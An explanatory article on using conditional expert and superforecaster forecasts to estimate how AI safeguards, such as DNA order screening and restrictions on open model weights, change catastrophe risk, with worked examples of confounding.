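# Conditional Forecasting Questions for Estimating How Safeguards Change the Risk of AI Catastrophe

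## What a conditional risk forecast is

A conditional risk forecast is an estimate of how probable some harm is, assuming that another specified event has happened. An insurer makes one when she estimates how likely a house is to burn down given that it has sprinklers. She can use records, because houses with and without sprinklers burn every year. People who study AI risk want the same kind of estimate for safeguards, which are measures intended to lower a risk, whether a company builds them into a product or a government writes them into law. For example, they want to know how likely it is that someone will start an epidemic with an AI system's help if firms that sell synthetic DNA must first check their customers. Records can't provide that estimate, so researchers ask people for theirs. The best-known exercise on AI is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks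 from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), for which 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters gave estimates.

### Why researchers ask people

The harms in question range from an epidemic that kills 100,000 people to the death of a tenth of humanity, and AI has not yet caused any of them. Nor has an AI-driven event met the much lower threshold of killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage. In May and June 2026 the institute asked its standing panel how likely such an event was before the end of 2050. The median expert's answer, in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), was 62%.

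Waiting for data on catastrophes would take too long to be useful. Suppose a catastrophe has a 0.8% chance of happening in any year and a safeguard halves that. The average wait for the first catastrophe would rise from 125 years to 250, and a decade of observation would not be enough to tell the two rates apart. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk of such attacks. But that bound doesn't show how much any one safeguard reduces the risk.

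AI companies' own procedures do not supply the figure either. A company typically tests a model for dangerous abilities and adds protections once the results cross a threshold. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) object in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that this procedure does not measure risk itself, so nobody can know how much the protections reduce it or whether they are enough.

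That leaves judgmental forecasting, in which people weigh the available evidence and give a number. The number matters because verbal estimates are easily misread. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, recall that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion a 30% chance of success and described this to President Kennedy as "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean good odds. They also cite a survey in which readers' interpretations of "a real possibility" ranged from 20% to 80%. A minister who hears that a law would "significantly" reduce a risk could misjudge the effect in the same way. Williams and colleagues concede that a number can suggest more certainty than the forecaster has.

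### The quantities

A conditional forecast is an estimate of how likely an outcome is if a stated condition holds. That condition is called the conditioning event. In an invented example, a forecaster estimates the chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will kill more than 1,000 people in 2030, with and without a law that makes AI companies verify the identity of anyone who uses their models for hacking-related work. The forecaster answers 2% if the law is not in force and 1.5% if it is. Both answers are conditional forecasts, and the conditioning event for each is whether the law is assumed to be in force or not.

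There are two ways to compare the answers. Dividing 1.5 by 2 gives a relative risk of 0.75, or a 25% reduction. Subtracting gives a fall of 0.5 percentage points, the unit for a difference between two percentages. A reader needs both, because a relative risk is silent about the size of the danger it applies to. The nuclear study by Williams and colleagues shows how much this can matter. They asked 110 specialists and 41 superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median specialist said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. The specialists thought that a secure crisis communications network among nuclear-armed states would cut the risk by 25%, the superforecasters by 15%. Those reductions look much alike. Applied to each group's own starting risk, they come to about 1.25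 percentage points and 0.15, a gap of roughly eight to one. (The multiplication is rough, since the person in the middle on one question need not be in the middle on the other.)

An unconditional forecast assumes nothing. A forecaster who does not know whether the identity law will pass has to average over both possibilities, weighting each by its chance:

risk = (chance of adoption × risk with the law) + (chance of no adoption × risk without it)

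If she puts the adoption probability at 40%, her unconditional forecast is 0.4 × 1.5% + 0.6 × 2%, which is 1.8%. Comparing the 1.5% with the 1.8% gives a reduction of only 0.3 points, because the 1.8% already includes part of the law's expected benefit. If she puts adoption at 90%, the unconditional forecast drops to 1.55% and the same comparison gives a reduction of only 0.05 points, though her conditional forecasts have not changed.

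A policymaker wants to know the safeguard's effect, which is the difference in risk between adopting it and not adopting it, with everything that does not result from it held the same. The 0.5-point difference equals that effect only if the forecaster imagined two worlds that differ in nothing but the law and its consequences. Later events cannot show whether she did, because 2030 will arrive either with the law or without it, and only one of her two forecasts can be compared with what happens.

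The same caution applies to conditions other than safeguards. In the 2026 panel survey, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The relative risk is 5, but the Forecasting Research Institute claims only that such scenarios partially identify the risk that rapid progress adds.

### Asking for the outcome or for the steps

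The invented question was about the final outcome. Researchers can instead break the path to harm into steps, ask about each one, and combine the answers themselves. Murray and colleagues' method uses four factors: the number of attackers, how often each tries in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attempt does. Experts give a range for each factor, and a computer draws from those ranges many thousands of times to produce a distribution for the total damage.

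In the cyberattack example, a forecaster might expect 0.1 serious attempts a year (one every ten years) and give each a 20% chance of success, for a risk of about 2% a year. If she thinks the law would lower the 20% to 15%, the risk falls to about 1.5%. The answer is the same as before, but a critic can now see her reasoning and, for example, accept the 0.1 but dispute the 15%. The calculation also keeps the other steps fixed unless someone changes them, which is close to what the definition of an effect requires.

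However, a model includes only what its builder thought to put in. If the law also deterred a fifth of would-be attackers, attempts would fall to 0.08 a year and the risk to 1.2%. A model with only one step changed leaves this out, while a person answering the direct question may have allowed for it without saying so. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) describes the opposite case: if AI makes an attack easier, more people may try one, and a risk estimate that ignores this link could be far too low.

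Righetti used both methods on the same people. Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters gave ranges for each parameter of a six-parameter model, saw what the model implied, and then gave an "all things considered" estimate that could differ from it. Several estimates did differ somewhat, but overall the model remained a good approximation. Splitting up the problem still left wide uncertainty, with the typical range covering about one order of magnitude for the number of capable attackers, two for the chance of an epidemic, and three for expected deaths. The group was also small, and its members had read Righetti's own estimates beforehand. Righetti acknowledges that this taught them more about the problem but may have kept their answers close to those estimates.

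### Who answers, and their record

Domain experts understand how the risk arises. For the nuclear study, Williams and colleagues required five years of relevant experience, or two years and a relevant graduate degree. Superforecasters are chosen for their record of accurate forecasts. According to *Asking Better Questions* (2023), the term goes back to a four-year tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began in 2011. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers recruited volunteers, picked the most accurate 2%, and put them in teams, which beat the agency's own analysts.

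According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, most of the tournament questions behind that record concerned geopolitical events more than a month and less than a year away, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill someone in 2013. The questions were short-range because forecasters can be scored only when a question resolves, and organisers who want to find, reward and retrain good forecasters cannot wait ten years for the results. Williams and colleagues put the bulk of the evidence for sustained accuracy at horizons of one to six months. When Open Philanthropy examined older long-range predictions for *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, it could learn little, because the predictions were often worded too loosely to judge and rarely included a probability.

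*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) is one of the few direct tests of long-range forecasting. It scored predictions that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists predicted more accurately than generalists which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not which borders would move. Accuracy fell as forecasts looked further ahead, and it fell faster on topics where expertise had not helped in the short run. The study used slow-changing topics to give forecasters what Tetlock and colleagues call a sporting chance, so forecasts about AI would probably be less accurate.

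In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants. By the time of its review, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Superforecasters and domain experts scored almost identically overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, which is one reason studies of this kind report medians. The most relevant finding for catastrophe forecasts is that participants' accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with how high they rated the long-run risks, so we can't use the scores to tell whose view of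 those risks to trust.

In another study, superforecasters did better than virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked people to predict the results of a randomised trial of whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. Of the novices with AI access, 5.2% succeeded. The median superforecaster had predicted 16% and the median virologist 40%, though the samples were small and the gap between the two groups of forecasters could be chance. Being a superforecaster is good evidence of accuracy on events due within a year, but much weaker evidence of accuracy on rare disasters several years away.

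### Two doubts about the answers

A conditional forecast can be accurate without measuring how much a safeguard changes the risk. Williams and colleagues give the example of an arms treaty between the United States and Russia. A forecaster who learns that the two countries will sign one might lower her estimate of nuclear catastrophe because the treaty leaves fewer weapons to use, or because signing it shows that relations have improved. Only the reduction in weapons is an effect of the treaty, and the researchers told their participants to count only that. The same problem can make a safeguard look worse than it is. If a government is most likely to require DNA screening just after a foiled attack, then worlds with screening are on the whole more dangerous, and an accurate conditional forecast will make the law look useless. Statisticians call this confounding, and the blogger dynomight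 points out in *Prediction market does not imply causation* that conditional probabilities are no better than correlations at establishing a cause.

The other doubt is whether a forecast reflects the forecaster's beliefs about risk or how much they like the policy. Someone who has spent years campaigning for a safeguard may sincerely overrate it, or may exaggerate its effect to help the cause. Experts are more prone to this because their professional standing is often tied to the subject. Tetlock and colleagues suspected that specialists have career incentives to exaggerate the value of their knowledge, and expected them to overestimate the danger in their own fields. But superforecasters have political opinions too. Williams and colleagues asked all their participants to rank the nuclear policies by how much they wanted each one implemented, so each person's preferences can be compared with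 their forecasts.

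## What forecasters have been asked about AI safeguards, and what they answered

Researchers have rarely asked forecasters about specific AI safeguards. The most detailed attempt is the 2025 study of biological risk, which covered technical safeguards and a law. In most other exercises, forecasters had to assume fast or slow AI progress, or several safeguards at once.

### The biorisk study

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* is a memo on the results of a study of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. (LLMs, or large language models, are the AI systems behind chatbots.) The institute recruited the experts from top-ranked molecular biology labs, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, major workshops on AI and biosecurity, and biosecurity think tanks. Most had a doctorate. Twenty-seven reported expertise in both biosecurity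 and laboratory biology, eleven in biosecurity only and eight in laboratory biology only. The institute calls this the largest study of expert views on how LLMs might enable the use of biological weapons, but with 46 experts the results could still depend on who was recruited. People who attend workshops on AI and biosecurity probably worry about the subject more than biologists in general do, and the memo has no breakdown of answers by background.

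Everyone forecast the same outcome, a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. These were the median expert's answers:

| What the expert assumes | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables 50% of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same 50%, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

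The 1.5% and 1.25% forecasts are for separate scenarios. The institute asked about thirteen AI capabilities, and some of the others raised the forecasts by about as much. The superforecasters gave similar answers. Oddly, the test score raised experts' forecasts slightly more than half of all non-experts being able to make a live virus. The gap is too small to support a firm conclusion, but it suggests that many experts treated each assumption as a sign that AI had become very capable in general, rather than estimating what that one capability would add.

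The institute told the experts to assume that AI had enabled either 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesise living influenza virus, and then asked how the risk would change if certain measures were in place. The first set of measures required AI companies to keep their most advanced models proprietary, meaning that the developer keeps the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) to itself, and to protect these models against jailbreaking, the use of prompts that trick a model into helping when it should refuse. The second was a law in major economies requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders for suspicious requests.

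The Forecasting Research Institute leaves the ban on open weights out of its list of key findings and mentions it only further down, but the ban may account for a good part of the reduction. Anyone who can download a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing, so protections against jailbreaking do little for open-weight models. The 0.4% figure is therefore conditional on a ban on publishing the weights of leading models, which is a much more contested policy than asking companies to harden their chatbots.

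With both sets of measures, the median risk falls from 1.25% to 0.4%, a drop of 0.85 percentage points, or 68% (a relative risk of 0.32). The scenario raises the risk 0.95 points above the baseline, so the safeguards remove about 89% of the risk that AI adds. Since each epidemic in question kills at least 100,000 people, a fall of 0.85 points means at least 850 fewer expected deaths a year.

These differences between medians can mislead, though. Suppose three experts put the risk without safeguards at 0.3%, 1.25% and 5%, and the risk with safeguards at 0.2%, 1% and 0.4%. The medians are 1.25% and 0.4%, as in the study, which suggests that safeguards remove about two-thirds of the risk. But the experts expect reductions of 33%, 20% and 92%, so the median expected reduction is only a third. This invented example is rather extreme, but it is consistent with the published medians. The institute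 could settle the matter by calculating each expert's reduction and taking the median.

The institute gives figures only for the 50% scenario with both sets of measures in place. For the 10% scenario, it reports that the two sets together again brought the risk back close to the baseline, but the text gives no figure for that result or for either set alone. A legislator who can pass a screening law but has no hope of banning open weights therefore lacks a separate estimate for screening. She can't get one by splitting the 68% in two, because the effects may overlap. If the model protections already stop most novices from getting help, screening has fewer attackers left to catch, and each measure would reduce the risk more on its own than when added to the other.

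Righetti's model, which covers attacks by individuals or very small groups, is the closest published match to the 10% scenario. It assumes that AI raises the share of science graduates who can synthesise a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and that it also helps them plan an attack. Without further mitigations, the annual chance of such an attack causing an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13% for the higher figure. The reviewers' medians were lower, at 0.1% and 0.6%. Righetti's figure for a ten-point rise among graduates is not far below the study's figure for half of all non-experts, even though it leaves out state programmes and laboratory accidents. Either the experts in the study thought that the first 10% adds most of the risk, or they were less worried than Righetti at every level. The two sources are not independent, because the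 institute helped run Righetti's survey.

### What the experts thought they were answering

Neither the memo nor the institute's longer post gives the exact wording of the questions, so it is unclear from them whether the institute told respondents to count only the effects of the safeguards themselves, as the nuclear survey's researchers did. Without that instruction, an expert could take the screening laws as a sign of wider cooperation on biosecurity, much as a forecaster might take an arms treaty as a sign of better relations, and give a lower estimate of the risk than screening alone would justify.

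Questions that assume a capability and then add a safeguard against it are also ambiguous. One expert might take the assumption to mean that half of non-experts can already make influenza, in which case protections on AI models come too late to do much, because people have already had the help. Another might take it as the result of a trial in which volunteers used an unrestricted model. Protections can then keep most of the public from getting that help, and the reduction is large. The size of the drop suggests that most experts read it the second way, or that they expected most of the benefit to come from screening.

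### A condition that came true early

The test in the second row of the table is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, built with the Center for AI Safety. It measures how well someone can troubleshoot complicated virology experiments. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the virologists, each compared on questions from their own speciality.

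The study asked experts to suppose that AI matched the best of five teams of virologists in the first quarter of 2026. Most participants did not expect this until after 2030. After the survey, the Forecasting Research Institute worked with SecureBio to compare o3 with teams of virologists, and found that it already matched the top team by April 2025. The institute thinks AI has probably also met another of the study's conditions, strong performance on long written questions about creating biological threats. The experts had expected AI to reach most of the capabilities in the study between 2030 and 2040.

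The median expert put the risk for 2028 at 0.3% with nothing assumed and at 1.5% if AI passed the test. AI has passed the test, so the forecasts, taken at face value, now imply a risk of 1.5%, five times the original estimate.

The two numbers also reveal how unlikely the expert must have thought the condition. Her 0.3% has to average over worlds where AI passes by early 2026 and worlds where it does not. If she gave passing a probability of *p*, those worlds alone contribute *p* × 1.5% to the total, and that can't be more than 0.3%, so *p* can be at most 20%. At a more realistic 5%, the risk in the worlds where AI fails the test works out at about 0.24%. (For a group's medians this holds only roughly.)

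The 1.5% estimate is open to question for two reasons. An expert who sees a milestone arrive five years early can conclude either that AI is moving faster than she expected or that the test is a poorer guide to danger than she thought. The wet-lab trial that Parry and colleagues asked about, in which few novices with AI access succeeded, supports the second conclusion. And if she pictured a world in which AI had advanced rapidly on every front by 2026, part of her 1.5% came from that broader progress and not from the test.

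The error about dates was not unusual. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the latest 18 months of AI progress and found that, as in the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters underestimated progress more than experts did. This is a good argument for conditional questions, because a forecaster who is wrong about when AI will reach a capability may still be right about what follows once it does. Asking about the two separately keeps errors about timing out of the estimate of what follows, whereas the unconditional 0.3% included them.

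### Assuming a pace of progress

In the ninth wave of its standing panel, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute made AI progress itself the condition. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, by 2030 it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The outcome was an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive, within a period of five years. The median expert's 2% and 10% for 2100 were the last of three pairs of answers:

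| Catastrophe by the end of | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

With no scenario assumed, the panel's median expert put the risk by 2100 at 5%, which falls between the two as it should.

None of these numbers measures the effect of a safeguard. The difference of 8 percentage points by 2100 between the rapid and slow scenarios is not the benefit of a policy that slows AI down. Progress could also be slow because of technical limits, and a forecaster who assumes slow progress has no reason to picture a government holding it back. A government that held AI back by force would also cause other changes, such as secret projects or a rival country taking the lead, which would carry their own risks.

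The forecasts also reflect safeguards that the questions didn't mention. In their written reasons, some forecasters expected smaller disasters to push governments to adopt protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. The 10% risk estimate therefore already includes the effect of whatever response they expected, so subtracting a safeguard's benefit from it could count the same protection twice.

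The panel's answers contain one sign that the experts kept the rest of the world fixed. The institute also asked about a catastrophe of the same size from any cause. Under rapid progress, the median expert said 15%, which leaves about 5 points for causes other than AI. Under slow progress, the median expert attributed roughly 30% of the total risk to AI. The median estimate for AI was 2%, so the total would be about 6.7%, which leaves 4.7 points for other causes. The remainder is almost the same in both scenarios, as it would be if the experts had changed only the part due to AI. This calculation mixes medians from different questions, so it is suggestive at best.

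The cybercrime forecasts seem harder to interpret. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. The median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion, about 52% more, if it is rapid. But the experts also expected losses to differ in 2026, with $25 billion in the slow scenario and $31 billion in the rapid one. The year was nearly half over when they answered, and AI in 2030 can't cause crime in 2026. Faster progress during 2026 may explain some of the gap. The rest would have to come from experts treating rapid progress as evidence about what was already true when they answered. The institute has also studied safeguards against AI-enabled cyberattacks, but it did so privately.

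One survey question was about a safeguard, but only about whether governments would adopt it. The median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute decided that this did not count because the models were already out. Most people would see the suspension as a government restricting an AI model, and a forecaster who had pictured such events would have been answering a somewhat different question. Forecasters asked how much such a restriction would lower the risk could misread the question in the same way. The institute has not reported a forecast of that effect.

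### Comparing with and without a bundle of measures

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, came closer to asking what safeguards do. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, they asked 272 experts for the probability of different levels of harm from 24 kinds of AI risk in the next five years, under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments continue their existing practices but add no further measures against AI risks. Under the other scenario, they put "pragmatic mitigations" in place.

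This design spells out the scenario without new safeguards, so the comparison does not depend on each expert's guess about which measures will pass. Under business as usual, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations, that number fell to five, including dangerous AI capabilities, extreme concentration of power, and weapons and cyberattacks, though the chance stayed above 5% for all 24.

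Counting risks above a threshold is a poor way to measure an effect, because a risk that falls from 10.5% to 9.5% counts as much as one that disappears. Saeri and colleagues treat 10% as a reference point and warn that small changes in how they defined the levels of harm could move a risk across it. But the thresholds do give rough bounds. The business-as-usual figure for dangerous capabilities was 21.5%, and it stayed above 10% with mitigations, so the measures removed at most just over half of the risk. The figure for risks from competition between AI developers or states was 16.6%, and it fell to between 5% and 10% with mitigations, a reduction of 40% to 70%. The biorisk study's 68% reduction is near the top of that range, which is not surprising because that study assumed two measures targeted at a single threat, while Saeri and colleagues assumed realistic measures against all the risks.

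The absolute risk estimates are hard to compare across studies. In this study, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. Experts could therefore have had different harms in mind for the same risk. The figures are also means, which a few very high answers can pull up, whereas the institute reports medians. Its panel gave a 62% chance of a much smaller AI disaster by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such a disaster, if it happens, happens by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 15%, less than the 21.5% that Saeri and colleagues' experts gave to catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone. Because the estimates differ this much, the proportion by which a safeguard cuts the risk is probably safer to carry from one study to another than the cut in percentage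 points.

### Asking about a step along the way

Some questions in an earlier exercise were about developments that might come before a catastrophe, rather than the catastrophe itself. In 2023 Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, ran a two-day workshop with the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind that year's open letter calling for a six-month pause in leading AI development. The roughly 20 participants included AI and policy experts and Metaculus's own professional forecasters. The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030, which differed in how fast AI advances, how many actors lead the field, and whether companies and countries cooperate. The experts listed developments that would make each scenario more likely and ranked them by importance. The organisers then drew up US government policies and agreements between leading labs that might influence the top twenty or so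 developments, and mixed teams of experts and forecasters forecast the results.

One of the policy questions was about controls on computer hardware. Forecasters estimated the probability that more than ten actors would be at the forefront of AI in 2030, defined as having done a training run within a factor of ten of the computing power used for the first transformative AI system. The forecasts were 51% and 68%, the lower one presumably for the world with the controls. The difference of 17 percentage points is far larger than any that a question about catastrophe could produce, and people could observe the outcome in 2030 if transformative AI has arrived by then.

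The forecasts don't show how the number of leading companies affects the risk. Having fewer might reduce the race to cut corners, but it might also let one of them gain enormous power. The workshop chose to ask about the number of companies, though Metaculus acknowledges that hardware policies would have other notable effects. Each question had only five or six forecasts on average, and the organisers describe the numbers as having low to moderate resilience, so one more participant could have shifted a median noticeably. The workshop provides better evidence that people can turn policies into forecastable questions than it does about the policies themselves.

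### AI models as forecasters

Few studies separate one safeguard from another, partly because there are too few people to answer the questions. Ten safeguards, each present or absent, make 1,024 combinations, which is more than any expert will answer questions about, but AI models can cover them all. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard that regularly collects forecasts of catastrophes from four leading models and reports the median. In September 2026, the median chance of an AI-caused catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity was 0.47% by 2030 and 6% by 2050. For 2050, the individual models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, and the human experts on the institute's panel had said 2%.

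The dashboard's conditional forecasts are about AI capability, not safeguards. Each model forecasts the top score that AI will reach six months later on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and then forecasts the risk assuming a higher or lower score. When the models assumed a score at the 75th percentile of their own forecasts, the chance they gave of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times their unconditional forecast. The gap between forecasts that assume a high score and those that assume a low one would be wider. The institute has also published preliminary forecasts that assume particular policies.

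AI models' skill at conditional questions is less clear than their general forecasting record suggests. The institute found that a model had matched superforecasters on ordinary questions in July 2026. But Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that when the institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on them, apparently because they did not fully understand what it means to assume something. The experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 thought the models were still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions, but expected gradual improvement. They would not guess whether the models were better than the average smart person, and are preparing a benchmark to find out.

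## Why risk given a safeguard differs from the effect of the safeguard

A forecaster asked to assume that a safeguard is in place can do so in two ways. She can imagine learning that it was adopted and ask what else she should now believe about the world. Or she can imagine that someone intervened to put it in place, changing only what follows from the safeguard. Policymakers need forecasts based on the second assumption, but a plainly worded conditional question encourages forecasters to make the first.

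An insurer who learns that a house has sprinklers will lower her estimate of its fire risk, partly because sprinklers put out fires and partly because houses with sprinklers are more likely to be new, with modern wiring and owners who spend money on safety. If she instead has sprinklers installed in a randomly chosen house, the wiring stays the same, and the risk falls only by the effect of the sprinklers.

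Statisticians write the probability of fire after learning that there are sprinklers as P(fire | sprinklers), where the bar means "given". They write the probability after installing sprinklers as P(fire | do(sprinklers)), a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The "do" means that someone makes the thing happen, regardless of what would otherwise have decided it. So P(catastrophe | safeguard adopted) is a conditional probability, P(catastrophe | do(safeguard)) is an interventional one, and the effect of the safeguard is the difference between P(catastrophe | do(safeguard)) and P(catastrophe | do(no safeguard)). The philosopher Franz Huber argues in *Intervening is Conditioning* that probabilities after an intervention can be considered conditional probabilities of a certain kind. If he is right, the problem is what exactly people are asked to assume, not that they are asked to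 assume something.

### A government that may or may not be competent

Suppose forecasters want to know how likely an engineered epidemic is to start in a country next year, with and without a law that makes DNA suppliers screen their orders. They think there is a 50% chance that the country's government is competent. A competent government inspects laboratories and has good police, so the risk without screening is 0.5%. Under an incompetent government, it is 1.5%. Screening cuts the risk by 20% in both cases, to 0.4% and 1.2%. A competent government has an 80% chance of adopting screening, and an incompetent one has a 20% chance.

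Counting makes the result easier to see. Imagine 10,000 countries that fit this description:

| Government | Screening | Countries | Risk in each | Epidemics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | Yes | 4,000 | 0.4% | 16 |
| Competent | No | 1,000 | 0.5% | 5 |
| Incompetent | Yes | 1,000 | 1.2% | 12 |
| Incompetent | No | 4,000 | 1.5% | 60 |

The 5,000 countries with screening have 28 epidemics, a risk of 0.56%. The 5,000 without it have 65, a risk of 1.3%. Anyone who compares the two will conclude that screening cuts the risk by 57%.

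If all 10,000 countries were made to screen, the competent half would have 20 epidemics and the incompetent half 60, for a total of 80, or 0.8%. If none screened, the total would be 25 plus 75, which is 100, or 1.0%. The true effect of screening is therefore a 20% reduction in risk, as the example assumed.

A forecaster who answers 0.56% and 1.3% has answered the question as worded, and her figures would exactly match the results for all 10,000 countries. A colleague who answers 0.8% and 1.0% has the safeguard's effect right, but his forecasts will be wrong for both groups of countries. Training, better evidence and larger panels would all push forecasters towards 0.56% and 1.3%, so they would not bring the answers closer to the safeguard's effect and may move them further from it.

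Most of the apparent benefit existed before any law did. Without screening, the countries that adopt it would have had a risk of 0.7%, because four-fifths of them are well governed, while the countries that do not adopt it have 1.3%. Of the 0.74-point gap between the two groups, 0.60 points come from the kind of country and 0.14 from the screening. When a safeguard cuts the risk by the same proportion everywhere, there is a simple rule:

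apparent relative risk = true relative risk × (adopters' risk without the safeguard ÷ non-adopters' risk without it)

Here that is 0.8 × (0.7 ÷ 1.3), or 0.43, which is the 57% cut again.

### When danger brings the safeguard

Countries at higher risk may instead be more likely to adopt the safeguard. In a version of the example with the same numbers, the countries differ in how many people within their borders want to cause an epidemic. Low-threat countries have a risk of 0.5% without screening and 0.4% with it, and they adopt it with probability 0.2. High-threat countries have a risk of 1.5% without screening and 1.2% with it, and they adopt it with probability 0.8, since a government facing a real threat is more likely to act. Four-fifths of the countries with screening are high-threat, so the risk given screening is 0.2 × 0.4% + 0.8 × 1.2% = 1.04%. The risk given no screening is 0.8 ×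 0.5% + 0.2 × 1.5% = 0.70%.

Screening still prevents a fifth of the epidemics that would otherwise occur wherever it exists, but the risk is 49% higher where governments have it. A legislator who mistook the difference between the two forecasts for the law's effect would vote to repeal it, even though the forecaster has again made no mistake.

How strongly adoption depends on the underlying danger settles how far the forecasts stray:

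| Chance of adoption in low-risk and high-risk countries | Risk with screening | Risk without | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.56% | 1.30% | 57% cut |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.72% | 1.10% | 35% cut |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.80% | 1.00% | 20% cut |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.88% | 0.90% | 2% cut |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 1.04% | 0.70% | 49% rise |

The forecasts give the true effect only when adoption is equally likely in both kinds of country. An adoption probability of 0.6 in dangerous countries and 0.4 in the others is enough to make a useful law appear to have no effect. The two forces may also cancel out, in which case the forecasts happen to be right, but nobody could tell that from the numbers.

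The same arithmetic applies to the biorisk study's relative risk of 0.32. If the experts were comparing with a world that had no safeguards at all, many combinations of effects could produce that figure. The safeguards might halve the risk (0.5) in worlds that would have been 36% safer anyway (0.64), or cut it by 80% (0.2) in worlds that were 60% more dangerous to begin with (1.6). Both products are 0.32. The experts assumed the same level of AI capability with and without the safeguards, which removes one likely source of confounding, but they were free to imagine different governments and threats.

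### How it arises for AI safeguards

The most obvious reason for the difference is government competence. A state that manages to pass a good law on AI or DNA is probably better at many other things that prevent disasters, so the lower risk given the law partly reflects those other things. How much it does depends on how much the law's passage reveals about the government. For DNA screening in the United States, that may be little. Transformer's *AI and Synthetic DNA Could Be a Lethal Combination* notes that executive orders from both Biden and Trump tied federal funding to the use of suppliers that screen, and that the US government's AI Action Plan included screening too. When two such different administrations back a measure, its adoption is weak evidence about which sort of government is in charge. A strict licensing scheme for leading AI models would reveal more, since a forecaster who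 heard that it had passed could infer that the government was unusually worried about AI.

Warning events, which some of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected to lead to protective rules, work in the opposite direction. If a near miss in 2027 prompts a screening law, 2028 begins with the law in force, but also with proof that some people are willing and almost able to carry out an AI-assisted attack. The same pattern arises when AI companies add protections to models that cross test thresholds, because the most heavily protected models are then the ones with the most dangerous capabilities. An outsider asked about misuse should therefore often give a higher risk for a model with maximum protections than for one with hardly any, even if the protections work well.

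Counting only outcomes that come after the law doesn't solve this problem. It does exclude one sort of backwards causation, which dynomight illustrates with a case where voters demand a climate treaty because emissions have already risen, so that a useless treaty appears to have raised them. But the near miss in 2027 comes before the law and bears on the risk after it. The same post makes this point with the example of a company that dismisses its chief executive.

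Safeguards also tend to arrive in bundles. The Belfer Center, a policy institute at Harvard, recommends that the United States have licensed auditors enforce biosecurity safeguards in leading AI models, require screening of all synthetic DNA orders longer than 50 nucleotides, and then extend the framework to other countries by treaty. A forecaster who hears only that screening is in force could reasonably suspect that the audits are too. If screening cuts the risk by 20% and audits cut what remains by 25%, the two together cut it by 40%, and a question that mentions only screening would attribute all 40% to it. Here one has to be careful about what counts as a consequence. If the screening law creates an agency that goes on to demand audits, the audits are part of the law's effect. If both measures were simply in the same bill, they are not. (For a legislator who can vote only on the whole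 bill, 40% is the right number anyway.)

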